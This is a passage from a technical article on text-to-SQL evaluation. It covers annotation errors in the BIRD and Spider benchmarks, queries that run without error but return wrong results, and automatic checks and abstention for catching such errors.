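SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT order_id) FROM refunds;  -- reference query
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds;                  -- generated query
```

The reference query counts each refunded order once, while the generated query counts refunds. Both return 2 because each refunded order has one refund. If Ana received a second refund on order 1, the reference query would still return 2 and the generated query would return 3.

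For the opposite error, suppose the question is "How many customers have placed an order?" The right answer is 2 (Ana and Ben). If the annotator counted the customer column without DISTINCT, the reference query returns 3. Then a system that correctly answers 2 fails, and one that makes the same mistake as the annotator passes.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) gives a real example of a generated query matching the reference result by luck. The reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The results were equal because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

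### Comparing queries on more than one database

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database with the same schema. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of SQL queries, so researchers approximate it by comparing the queries' results on more databases.

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) choose a small set of databases for each reference query, and a generated query must return the same result as the reference on all of them. To choose the databases, they make "neighbours" of the reference by changing one detail at a time. For a reference that selects people with `age >= 34`, the neighbours include `age > 34` and `age >= 33`. They generate databases with random contents, adding values from the query and close variants, such as 34 and 35. They keep a database only if the reference returns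 a different result from a neighbour that the databases already kept do not distinguish from it. Distinguishing `>=` from `>` requires a person aged exactly 34, so the chosen databases test each part of the query.

For Spider, the researchers made an average of 94 neighbours per reference query and tried 1,000 random databases per schema. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their references, while the full procedure failed on less than 1%. A test suite can still miss a difference, so its score is an upper bound on the share of queries equivalent to the reference. The test suite also can't detect errors in the reference itself.

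Formal verification searches directly for a database on which the two queries return different results. Klopfenstein and colleagues' system, SpotIt, writes this condition as a logical formula, and a solver looks for data that satisfy it. For the conditions `id > 1` and `id > 2`, the solver finds a table with one row whose id is 2. SpotIt considers tables of up to five rows and runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm that the results differ. When it found such a database, the search took less than four seconds on average.

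The researchers applied SpotIt to queries that ten systems had written for BIRD's development questions. When they rejected every query that SpotIt could distinguish from its reference query, the systems' scores fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. CSC-SQL, which ranked first under the usual scoring, fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and dropped to fourth place.

Most of that fall came from errors in the reference queries. When the researchers inspected 50 of the CSC-SQL queries that SpotIt had rejected, they found that the reference was wrong in 32 cases, the generated query was wrong in 13, and the question was ambiguous in five. If the sample is typical, wrong queries that happened to match the reference result added only about 3.5 points to CSC-SQL's score.

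One of the faulty references looks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator tried to exclude two codes for normal results, "-" and "+-", by writing `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text "+-" on its own as false, so the query excludes only "-". SpotIt could distinguish all ten systems' queries from this reference, but on BIRD's data they returned the same date of birth as the reference did.

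Zhu and Choi found a higher rate of apparent lucky matches. They used a similar tool to check a model's queries during training, on questions whose reference queries experts had corrected. The tool rejected 32.8% of the queries whose results had matched the reference's. They counted all of these as false matches, which may be too strict. A database that makes two queries return different results has to fit the schema, but it can still break a rule of the business that the schema doesn't record. For example, if a shop never refunds an order twice, counting refunds gives the same number as counting refunded orders.

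### Errors in the questions and references

In January 2026, Jin, Choi and colleagues at the University of Illinois published a large audit of both benchmarks, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They examined BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 distinct development questions, and Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake database system. The audit covered only 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions because the other reference queries were not public.

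The researchers worked in three stages:

1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model ran its own queries to check each annotation and wrote a report.
2. Two researchers independently reviewed every question the agent had flagged. If they disagreed, all four members of the group discussed it.
3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors that the company Arcwise had found earlier.

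The researchers found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider questions (62.8%). The agent had flagged 274 of the BIRD questions, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228 of those.

The group sorted the errors into four types. A question can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Type of error | Share of faulty BIRD questions | Share of faulty Spider questions | Example |
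|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 29% | 49% | The annotator gave latitude before longitude to a function that expects longitude first |
| The query misreads the data or schema | 58% | 58% | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query doesn't add them up |
| The query or hint relies on wrong background knowledge | 11% | 12% | For "grades 1 through 12", the query uses K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten |
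| The question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

The share of generated queries that BIRD scores incorrectly can differ from its 52.8% error rate. In the K-12 case, BIRD's hint defines K-12 as grades 1 through 12, so a system that follows the hint gives the same wrong answer as the reference and passes. Other errors don't change the result on the data present.

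The audit may also have missed errors, because the researchers did not review every unflagged question from scratch. Zhu and Choi, who also worked on the audit, later had experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions by hand, whether or not the agent had flagged them. Of these, 61.1% needed correction or removal, and the agent had found only 24.5% of the errors. The experts also made mistakes, and 16.2% of their first corrections failed a colleague's review.

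Those checks followed a strict standard that covered ties, duplicates and missing values, so a more lenient reviewer would count fewer errors. Arcwise had found errors in 161 of the Mini-Dev questions, or 32%. Even this lower figure is high for a benchmark where developers compete over a few points.

### Re-testing 16 systems

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six questions, they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer match by luck. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. These are some of the results:

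| System | Original questions | Corrected questions | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7th to joint 1st |
| GenaSQL | 64% | 81% | 6th to joint 1st |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14th to 5th |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4th to 13th |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1st to 7th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2nd to 11th |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15th to 16th |
| Average of all 16 | 62.4% | 70.5% | |

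Twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. Relative to the original scores, the changes ranged from a 7% drop for SFT CodeS-15B to a 31% gain for CHESS.

Faulty reference queries seem to account for most of the average gain. Some of the corrections also made questions clearer, which might have made them easier to answer, but the average was almost the same, 70.4%, when the researchers corrected only the reference queries and not the questions or hints. The extra database rows lowered the average on the corrected questions by about 1.3 points, from 71.8%, by removing lucky matches.

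The changes in rank are less reliable than the average. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. Ten of the systems originally scored between 56% and 62%, so a difference of a few points could move a system many places. GSR fell nine places although its score rose. The ranking on the original 100 questions closely resembled the ranking on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means identical rankings). The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, which with 16 systems could be due to chance.

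All 16 systems date from 2025 or earlier, and ten of them ran on GPT-4o. The best systems of late 2026 may gain or lose different amounts.

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, also found that correcting BIRD's reference queries changed the ranking of methods. After the corrections, models given a plain prompt with no solved examples overtook the leading prompting methods.

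### When annotators and models make the same mistake

Annotators and models often make similar mistakes. One question in BIRD is what percentage of a card game's cards without power are in French. The database has 31,053 such cards, and 14,892 of them have a French version, so the answer is about 48%. The reference query joins the cards to a table of translations, which produces one row for every language a card appears in. It then divides the number of French rows by the total number of rows and gets about 13%.

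The query should have used DISTINCT to count each card once. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter paper on the same audit, reports that OpenSearch-SQL left out DISTINCT on this question and three others, as the annotators had. BIRD's scoring counted all four wrong answers as correct. CHESS failed this question and four others where the annotators had left out DISTINCT.

Misreading the database was the most common mistake among both annotators and models. It affected 58% of the faulty BIRD questions and caused 41% of the model failures that Tian and Zhang classified. The two studies used different categories, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But annotators and models face the same difficulty, because a schema often doesn't show that a card has several translations or that an event has several budget rows.

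General knowledge is a partial exception. In Formula 1 results, "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the leader. BIRD's annotators didn't know this and didn't count these drivers as finishers. A current model may well know more about motor racing than an annotator, although the EntSQL results suggest that experts are far better than models at applying a company's own rules.

Models can also learn the annotators' mistakes. A model that Zhu and Choi trained on BIRD's uncorrected questions used DISTINCT correctly in only five of the 30 problems that required it. Such a model may score well on BIRD partly because it has learned the annotators' habits.

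### Corrections by the benchmark teams

According to BIRD, its developers corrected errors in the development set in September 2023, before the audit. The corrections raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. The developers also began to accept either one row or all of the tied rows when several rows tie for first place.

A full review followed in November 2025. Five doctoral researchers, supported by engineers and master's students, went through every development question and revised the questions, hints and queries (BIRD, 2025). The developers write that some ambiguity will always remain, and they plan to add a setting in which models can ask for clarification. They don't say how many errors they fixed. The audit by Jin and colleagues used older versions of the questions, so its 52.8% doesn't apply to the revised set.

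The errors fixed in the revision may explain why systems used to score much higher on BIRD's hidden test set than on its development questions. The gap was 8.5 points for GPT-4 in 2023, but averaged only 1.6 points for 16 models that BIRD's developers ran on the revised questions. The hidden set may always have had fewer errors. People scored 92.96% on it, which would be hard if many of its reference queries returned wrong results, unless they made the same mistakes as the annotators. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are secret.

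In July 2025 the Spider 2.0 team reworded 71 of the 121 questions that Jin and colleagues examined. The changes lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six questions. The team updated the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and colleagues had collected their data, so the current error rate may be lower.

XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* website lists a top score of 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow, which seems to conflict with an error rate above 60%. The October update may explain part of the discrepancy, and some errors don't affect the result. The lab also released the expected results in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, which makes it possible to tune a system to the benchmark's mistakes.

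Another problem with Spider 2.0-Snow is that some of its databases keep changing. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* analyses 32 questions on which the company's system failed to match the expected result. The company blames changed data for 20 of the failures, differences between database systems for five, missing databases for three and its own system for four. In one case, the expected count of users was 465, but the database now gives 467. Emergence AI had an interest in blaming the benchmark because it was judging its own system, but it lists the cause of each failure. It has published a 524-question version of the benchmark without the unstable questions.

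Jin and colleagues also released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One fixes only the reference queries, and the other also fixes the questions and hints. ReViSQL-K2.6 got its high scores on these versions.

### From a score to an error rate

A published score s relates to true accuracy as follows:

true accuracy = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

Here f is the share of passing queries that are wrong, and g is the share of failing queries that are right. In the re-test of 16 systems, corrections turned an average of 8.0 passes into failures and 16.4 failures into passes, which makes f about 13% and g about 44%. These estimates are rough because some of the questions also changed. For the average score of 62.4%, the formula gives a true accuracy of about 71%.

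With the same f and g, a system that scored 82% would have a true accuracy of about 79%, because a high score leaves fewer failures that could turn out to be right and more passes that could turn out to be wrong. But a stronger system probably has a different f and g. If only 2% of its passes were wrong and half of its failures were right, its true accuracy would be 89%. A system that scores 82% on BIRD could therefore plausibly be wrong on about 10% of the questions, or on more than 20%, instead of the 18% its score implies.

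A company's error rate could fall below that range if staff ask routine questions about a few tidy tables, or well above it if nobody supplies the definitions that BIRD gives in its hints. Users' questions also have more than one reasonable reading. Emergence AI counted an average of 10 to 12 ambiguities per Spider question, such as which time zone defines "February 2017". A query counts as correct on a benchmark if it matches the annotator's reading, but a manager asking the same question may have meant something else.

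Execution accuracy also treats all failures alike. A query that crashes and one that returns a believable but wrong sales total both score 0, although only the crash alerts the user.

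## Queries that run and return the wrong answer

A silent error occurs when a generated program runs without an error message but returns a wrong result. Researchers who study text-to-SQL usually call this a semantic error. In most of their counts for GPT-4o and later models, around nine in ten wrong queries ran normally, so the user got a plausible table or figure and no warning.

### What the database checks

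A database engine first checks that a query follows SQL syntax and that every table, column and function in it exists. It then runs the query, stopping if it reaches a time limit or an operation it can't perform. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe queries that failed in SQLite because they called YEAR(x), a MySQL function that SQLite doesn't have.

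The engine never receives the user's question, so it can't check whether the query answers it. If the shop owner asks for net sales and the model writes a query for total refunds, the engine returns the correct total for refunds, which isn't what the owner asked for.

Some engines also accept mistakes that others reject. One BIRD question asks for the Italian name of the set that contains a certain card. The card belongs to two sets, but the query that Shen and colleagues examined used `setCode = (SELECT ...)`, which compares the code with a single value. SQLite used the first set and ignored the second. PostgreSQL would have stopped with an error because the inner query returned two rows. Another query referred to a column that wasn't in the client table. SQLite instead used a column with the same name from the outer part of the query, which made the condition true for every row.

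### A join on the wrong column

The shop in the first section has two orders from Ana, for 100 and 50, and one from Ben for 80. Ana has received refunds of 20 and 10, so net sales are 200. This query matches the two tables on customer instead of order id:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) - COALESCE(SUM(r.amount), 0) AS net_sales
FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN refunds AS r ON o.customer = r.customer;
```

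Each of Ana's two orders now matches both of her refunds, which produces four rows:

| order id | customer | order amount | refund amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | Ana | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | Ana | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | Ana | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | Ben | 80 | null |

The order amounts add up to 380 and the refunds to 60, so the query returns 320. The query is valid because both tables have a customer column, and the result even has the right label, "net_sales".

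The size of the error depends on the data. A customer with n orders worth O in total and m refunds worth R in total should add O − R to net sales. If m is at least 1, this query adds mO − nR instead. For Ana, it adds 2 × 150 − 2 × 30 = 240 instead of 120. A customer with three orders and one refund adds O − 3R, which is too low, so errors for different customers can partly cancel. A customer with one order and one refund adds the right amount, so a developer who tested the query on a new shop without repeat customers would find nothing wrong.

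Database researchers call this multiplication of rows a fanout. *A Decade of Systems for Human Data Interaction* (2025) gives an example from advertising, where joining users to the adverts they saw repeats each user's figures once per advert and inflates the totals. In the shop, the query can avoid the problem by totalling each table separately:

```sql
SELECT (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0) FROM orders)
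     - (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0) FROM refunds) AS net_sales;
```

This returns 200, and would still be right if the shop refunded an order in two instalments. But summarising before a join doesn't suit every measure. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) points out that an average of averages is not the overall average. Ana's orders average 75 and Ben's average 80. The average of those two figures is 77.5, while the average of all three orders is 76.67.

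*SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a wrong join in a query for a BIRD question about how many women had opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The right answer is 26, but the query returned 0 because it searched for "jesenik" and "Female" where the database has "Jesenik" and "F". The wrong join matched client ids to account ids, which identify different things, so correcting only the two search values would have raised the result to 23. A user would probably question a count of 0 but not a count of 23.

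### Other common causes

A query can return rows it should leave out. One BIRD question asks for the codes of schools with more than 500 pupils, but the table also has rows that are not schools. Zhu and Choi found that a model filtered on pupil numbers but left out `AND School IS NOT NULL`, so its results included those other rows.

Date ranges often leave out the last day. Suppose the shop stores the time of each order and a query for January uses `order_time BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-01-31'`. A date without a time means midnight at the start of that day, so the query misses nearly all the orders placed on 31 January. If sales are steady, the total is about 3% too low, which few readers would notice. The condition `order_time >= '2026-01-01' AND order_time < '2026-02-01'` includes the whole month.

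Missing values can remove rows too. The condition `status <> 'cancelled'` excludes cancelled orders, but also every order with no status, because SQL treats a comparison with null as neither true nor false. `SUM` also skips nulls. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a shop with completed orders of $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order with no recorded amount. `SUM(amount)` returns $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders. If a clerk later enters $50 for the pending order, the query that includes pending orders returns $150 and the one that excludes them still returns $100.

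Databases sometimes store numbers as text, and text sorts character by character. Shen and colleagues describe a query for the fastest lap in a set of motor races. Sorting with `ORDER BY fastestLapSpeed DESC` put "91.610" above "257.320", because 9 comes after 2. Converting the column to numbers first would have sorted the laps correctly.

A query returns the wrong ratio if it divides by the wrong count. In the shop, one of the two customers has received a refund. If a query for the share of customers with refunds uses `COUNT(DISTINCT r.customer) * 1.0 / COUNT(o.order_id)`, it divides by the three orders and returns 33% instead of 50%. Shen and colleagues often found a wrong numerator or denominator in queries for ratios. In an example from Zhu and Choi, a model calculated an average price as `SUM(Price) / SUM(Amount)`, although each price was for a single unit. For ten units at $2 and one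 at $5, that formula gives $0.64 instead of $2.27.

Queries also count duplicates, as in the card-game question in the last section. For "How many molecules have a triple bond type?", Shen and colleagues found queries that used `COUNT(*)` on a table of bonds instead of `COUNT(DISTINCT molecule_id)`.

When asked for "the top product", models often write `ORDER BY units_sold DESC LIMIT 1`. If two products tie for first, this returns only one, and SQL doesn't specify which. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) uses this as its main example of a semantic error, because the user may have wanted both.

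In other cases the SQL is otherwise correct but uses the wrong measure. Gong and colleagues give the example question "What were the total sales last quarter?" for a table with columns for both gross and net sales. `SUM(gross_sales)` is right only if the manager asking means gross sales, which the model can't determine from the schema or the data.

### How common silent errors are

Gong and colleagues tested four text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's development questions, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Reward Blindness* (2026) lists the counts of wrong queries from that study:

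| System | Wrong queries | Wrong queries that ran | Share that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 684 | 589 | 86% |
| DIN-SQL | 989 | 835 | 84% |
| MAC-SQL | 631 | 601 | 95% |
| CHESS | 497 | 490 | 99% |

CHESS made the fewest errors, but only seven of its 497 wrong queries produced an error message. Of its queries that ran, 32% returned a wrong result, compared with 41% for the plain prompt.

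BIRD's faulty reference queries inflate these counts, because some queries marked wrong were right. On another benchmark, *DRL* (2026) inspected by hand 50 of the 382 GPT-4o queries that ran but failed the test, and found real errors in 40. Removing the same proportion of the table's silent errors, a fifth, would lower the plain prompt's share only from 86% to 83%.

Some of the 40 real errors would be easier for a user to notice than others. Seventeen queries returned too many or too few columns. Six used the wrong table, six left out the sorting or limit the question required, and five returned a similar but wrong column, such as a region's name instead of its code. In three queries, an inner join dropped the rows with a count of zero.

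In the largest manual study, Shen and colleagues spent about 840 hours sorting 4,602 wrong queries from four systems, run with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on BIRD and Spider. They set aside faulty references and ambiguous questions and counted 3,655 errors, of which only 389 (11%) were of kinds that normally stop a query from running.

That figure probably understates the number of queries that failed to run. The researchers labelled more than a third of the errors unclassifiable because the query needed a complete rewrite, and some of those queries apparently failed to run too. When their repair tool later checked the BIRD queries that MAC-SQL had written with GPT-3.5, it found 269 errors that kept a query from running, among 690 wrong queries. The hand count of such errors for that system was 96. With GPT-4o, the tool found 57 among 502 wrong queries. A query can have more than one error, so these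 figures imply that at least 61% of the wrong queries ran with GPT-3.5 and at least 89% with GPT-4o.

The share of silent errors probably rose because the stronger model eliminated a smaller proportion of them than of visible errors. In the hand count for MAC-SQL on BIRD, errors that stop a query fell from 96 to 17 after the switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, while semantic errors fell only from 304 to 156. The mistake with `=` and two card sets increased from 15 cases to 22.

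Results for newer models fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 113 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow and let it revise its queries after error messages. Of its final queries, 96.24% passed the database's syntax checks but only 61.95% were correct, so about 90% of the incorrect queries had passed the checks. The researchers then gave the model hints drawn from earlier mistakes on the same questions. The share of correct queries rose to 79.42%, and every query passed the checks, including the incorrect ones.

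Liang and colleagues asked a model they call GPT Sol for up to four queries on each of 155 ambiguous questions. Of the queries that matched neither accepted answer, 177 ran and six failed. Fifteen of the 177 matched once the researchers reordered the columns, so those were not real errors. In a sample of 100 mismatches from this model and another, 46 differed in their output columns and 28 in their tables or joins.

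People make silent errors too, but their mistakes seem to produce error messages more often than models' mistakes do. *SQLRepair* (2021) reports on 52 students who wrote 2,204 wrong queries, of which 1,511 (69%) had semantic errors and the rest had syntax errors. Many of these queries were repeated attempts at the same problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for a model's final answers.

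### Why self-correction misses them

Many text-to-SQL systems return error messages to the model so that it can repair its query. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this repair in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*. Their system answers questions about ALeRCE, a database of changing objects in the night sky that has 25 tables and 304 columns. It selects the relevant tables and columns, judges the question's difficulty, plans the harder queries step by step and then writes the SQL.

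If the query fails or takes more than two minutes, the system tries once to correct it, with separate prompts for timeouts, missing tables or columns, and other errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, this step fixed every error except some timeouts and one reference to a column that didn't exist. When the model wrote simple queries without the step-by-step method, correction raised the share that returned exactly the right rows from 84% to 94%.

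With both the step-by-step method and correction, the results on the 52 test questions were:

| Difficulty | Questions | Exactly the right rows | All the required columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 32 | 97% | 94% |
| Medium | 10 | 44% | 72% |
| Hard | 10 | 59% | 49% |

Although the model answered each question ten times, there were only ten medium and ten hard questions, so the difference between those two groups may be due to chance. The drop from simple questions to these harder ones is much larger. Estévez and colleagues report that self-correction did not fix semantic errors. It starts only after an execution error, so it never examined queries that ran but returned the wrong objects. On medium questions, the model had more trouble with rows than with columns, because getting the rows right requires every join and filter to be correct.

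Silent errors can also come from information that people supply. For some questions, the researchers gave the model dates converted into the day numbers that astronomers use. One of their examples gives 60173 for 17 August 2024, but that is the number for 17 August 2023. A query with the wrong number would run normally and search the wrong year. If the reference query used the same number, the test would count the result as correct.

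More repair attempts don't solve the problem. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system for Chicago's crime records that checks each query and retries after a failure. The system got all 160 queries that failed at first to run, but four to six questions in each test run still got a wrong result. Most of these errors came from a different reading of an ambiguous question or from different query logic. The system could also introduce an error after a correct query, because the model that wrote the final answer received only the first ten rows of the result.

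A system could instead show the model the result of every query, including those that ran. Shen and colleagues tried this with MAC-SQL's GPT-3.5 queries. They asked the model to rewrite each query, either with no feedback or with its execution result:

| Type of error | Before | Rewritten without feedback | Rewritten with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that stop a query | 96 | 60 | 46 |
| Semantic errors | 304 | 221 | 232 |

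The feedback helped with errors that stop a query, but not with semantic errors. An error message often includes the name of the missing column or function. A result such as 320 contains no information about the join, so the model would need the right total to detect the error.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-SQL*, work around this during training. They run a wrong query one clause at a time, record how each clause changes the rows, and compare those changes with the difference between the final result and the correct one. For example, if the final result is missing rows and the WHERE clause removed rows, they penalise the WHERE clause. But the method needs the correct result, which a user who asks a new question doesn't have.

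### The same errors in Python

Python programs can fail silently in the same ways. Many data analysis programs use pandas, a library that handles tables. Joining the shop's tables with `orders.merge(refunds, on="customer", how="left")` produces the same five rows as the faulty SQL query, and subtracting the two totals again gives 320.

Cleaning and grouping data can also drop values without raising an error. The pandas function `to_numeric` normally stops at text it can't read as a number, but a common setting, `errors="coerce"`, replaces the text with a missing value. If a file contains the amounts "100", "50" and "1,080", the comma makes the last one unreadable. A later sum skips it and returns 150 instead of 1,230. Pandas also leaves out rows with a missing category when it groups a table, unless the programmer changes the default. The regional totals in a sales report might then add up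 to less than total sales.

Such mistakes are common. When Hasegawa and colleagues tested a Python-writing system on government data, more than half of its errors were missed conditions or faulty conversions. A program with either kind of error can still run normally.

### Compared with a wrong direct answer

A wrong direct answer and a silent query error can look identical to the owner, because both reach her as a fluent sentence with a believable figure. But the query gives her, or someone who knows SQL, more to check. The condition `o.customer = r.customer` is visible in its text, and a colleague can find the mistake by running the query on the example's five rows, where it is easy to work out that the answer should be 200.

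Rerunning a query is less useful as a check than asking a model again for a direct answer. If the owner asks the model several times, an arithmetic slip may produce different figures and so show her that something is wrong. A saved query returns 320 every time until the data change. If she puts it in a monthly report, the same fault inflates every month's figure, so the trend may look reasonable.

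A query that passed a check can also return wrong results later. Liang and colleagues took pairs of queries representing two readings of the same question, swapped two values in one column of the database, and reran both. In 424 of 1,206 cases, the two queries agreed before the swap and disagreed afterwards. The shop's faulty join would similarly give the right total until a customer with a refund placed a second order.

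Once someone finds the fault, the query is easier to fix than direct answers would be. Changing "customer" to "order_id" on both sides of the join condition corrects every future report, and rerunning the query on the stored data corrects the past ones. With direct answers, the owner would have to check each month's figure separately.

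## Automatic checks, abstention and approved definitions

Database engines don't warn users about silent errors, so developers add protections. Some systems check queries for signs of errors, some give no answer when confidence is low, and some build queries only from definitions that people have approved. Automatic checks miss many errors and reject many correct queries. Approved definitions can rule out certain errors, but only for questions that somebody planned for.

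### Warning signs in a query and its result

Gong and colleagues built SQLens to look for common signs of a wrong query. It runs nine tests that need only the query and the database, and asks a language model for five more judgements. One test runs each search condition separately. In the Jesenik example from the last section, the condition for "jesenik" matches no rows, so SQLens raises a warning.

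The table shows how six of the 14 signals performed on queries from CHESS, the most accurate of the four systems tested. CHESS wrote 490 wrong queries that ran:

| Warning sign | Share of warnings that were right | Wrong queries found |
|---|---|---|
| The result is empty, or a column contains only zeros or nulls | 98.5% | 65 |
| One condition matches no rows | 81.3% | 52 |
| The schema has no link to support a join | 100% | 2 |
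| The query joins more tables than it needs | 55.1% | 43 |
| A value in the query also appears in another, more suitable column | 38.9% | 28 |
| A language model judges the query wrong | 50.3% | 77 |

The most reliable large group of warnings came from empty or blank results, which a user might have questioned anyway.

The join test would catch the shop's faulty join on customer, because the schema links the two tables only by order id. But if the shop also had a customer table that the other two referred to, SQLens would accept the join. The test shows that two columns identify the same thing, which doesn't guarantee that joining on them gives the right total.

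SQLens combines the signals by estimating each one's reliability from how often they agree, without using any correct answers. About 32% of the CHESS queries that ran were wrong. The combined check found 44.7% of the errors, and 52.5% of the queries it flagged were wrong. These figures imply that about 24% of the queries it didn't flag were still wrong. The three error rates (32%, 52.5% and 24%) are all too high because some of BIRD's reference queries are faulty.

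Asking the model whether its query was correct worked much worse, finding 15.7% of the wrong CHESS queries and 7.8% of the wrong MAC-SQL queries. The warnings also helped with repairs. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet debugged queries generated from a plain prompt, it fixed 22 and broke 21 without the warnings, compared with 66 fixed and 16 broken with SQLens.

### Translating the query back into a question

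Another check, called a round-trip check, tests whether the SQL matches the user's question. One model call is given the SQL and the schema, but not the user's question, and writes the question that the SQL seems to answer. A second call compares this with the original question and scores the match from 1 to 5. If the SQL counts refunds but the user asked about refunded orders, the two questions should differ.

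Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. They accepted queries that scored at least 4 and compared the method with two others. In direct critique, the model reads the question and the SQL and gives a verdict. In a test on invented data, the model makes up a tiny database and the answer the question should have on it, and then a database engine runs the query to check whether the result matches.

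| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round trip | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Invented data | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| Round trip and invented data must both accept | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

The round trip alone therefore missed about two thirds of the wrong queries. The study's headline result, that verification caught 64% of errors, matches the figure for the strictest combination, which also rejected almost a third of the correct queries.

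Combining the checks helps because they tend to miss different errors. If the round-trip and invented-data checks failed independently, both would accept 0.658 × 0.595 = 39.2% of the wrong queries, close to the 40.2% observed. But running both takes four model calls and more than 90 seconds per question.

The wrong queries that passed both checks often left out a requested column or used a filter that was too broad. The shop's faulty join might also pass a round trip, because its result is labelled "net_sales" and the model could write "What were net sales?" without taking the join into account. Invented data would expose the error if they included a customer with two orders and a refund, but not if every customer had only one order.

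Errors in the benchmarks make the checks look worse than they are. Alrashed and colleagues reviewed 90 reference queries that the invented-data check had rejected. In 63 cases, they found a problem with the query or its question. From this sample, they estimate that the check actually rejects about 4% of correct queries and accepts about 41% of wrong ones. They did not make the same estimate for the other checks.

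### How well models recognise wrong SQL

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, avoided unreliable reference queries by having experts label 2,018 pairs of questions and SQL queries. The experts sorted the errors into nine categories and 31 subcategories. In one example, the user asks for students who have no friends, but the query uses INTERSECT instead of EXCEPT and returns the students who do have friends.

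The language models tested judged 75.16% of the pairs correctly on average. A checker with about that accuracy can raise more false alarms than correct warnings, because most queries from a good system are right. Suppose a system writes 80 correct and 20 wrong queries, and a checker is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It flags 15 of the wrong queries and 20 of the correct ones.

Liu, Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for errors in BIRD's reference queries and then checked its findings by hand. They confirmed errors in 106 of the development questions (6.91%). Jin and colleagues later applied a stricter standard, which also covered the wording of the questions, and found problems in 52.8% of a selection of the development questions. Even allowing for the stricter standard, the gap suggests that GPT-4o missed many faulty queries.

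Newer models may do better, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly as a direct critic. It caught 22.5% of the wrong queries and accepted 93.8% of the right ones, which would mean 58% accuracy on an equal mix. The faulty labels in that test probably lowered this figure. The two studies also used different queries and prompts, so their results don't show whether models have improved.

### Agreement among repeated samples

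Self-consistency, described earlier as a way to choose among several queries, can also help determine whether to trust a system's answer. If 45 out of 50 queries return the same result, the system's confidence in that result is 90%.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 508 reworded Spider questions, with 50 queries per question from each of four models trained to write SQL. For XiYan-32B, the most accurate of the four, right answers had higher agreement scores than wrong ones in only about 67% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. The probability the model assigned to its own text did slightly better, at 70%.

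Agreement is a weak signal because a model can repeat the same mistake in all 50 queries, and the system then reports complete confidence.

Reported results for agreement can also be too favourable. Evaluations usually use the same database to group queries that agree and to check whether the answer is right. A wrong query that happens to return the correct result on that database is then grouped with the correct queries and marked as correct. Liu, Qiao and colleagues compared scores based on the benchmark's single database with scores based on a test suite of many databases. Every agreement score looked better when the same data was used for both grouping and labelling. For XiYan-32B, grouping queries with the suite had an 8.3-point advantage when the suite supplied the labels, but only a 1.5-point advantage when two SQL experts did, which could be due to chance. The advantage fell less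 for Kwai-32B, from 9.2 points with the suite's labels to 7.0 with the experts'.

### When declining to answer is worthwhile

A system that suspects an error can abstain, which means declining to answer. Alrashed and colleagues tried this with a system that answered 73% of questions correctly. When it answered only if all three of their checks accepted the query, the results per 100 questions were roughly these:

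| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
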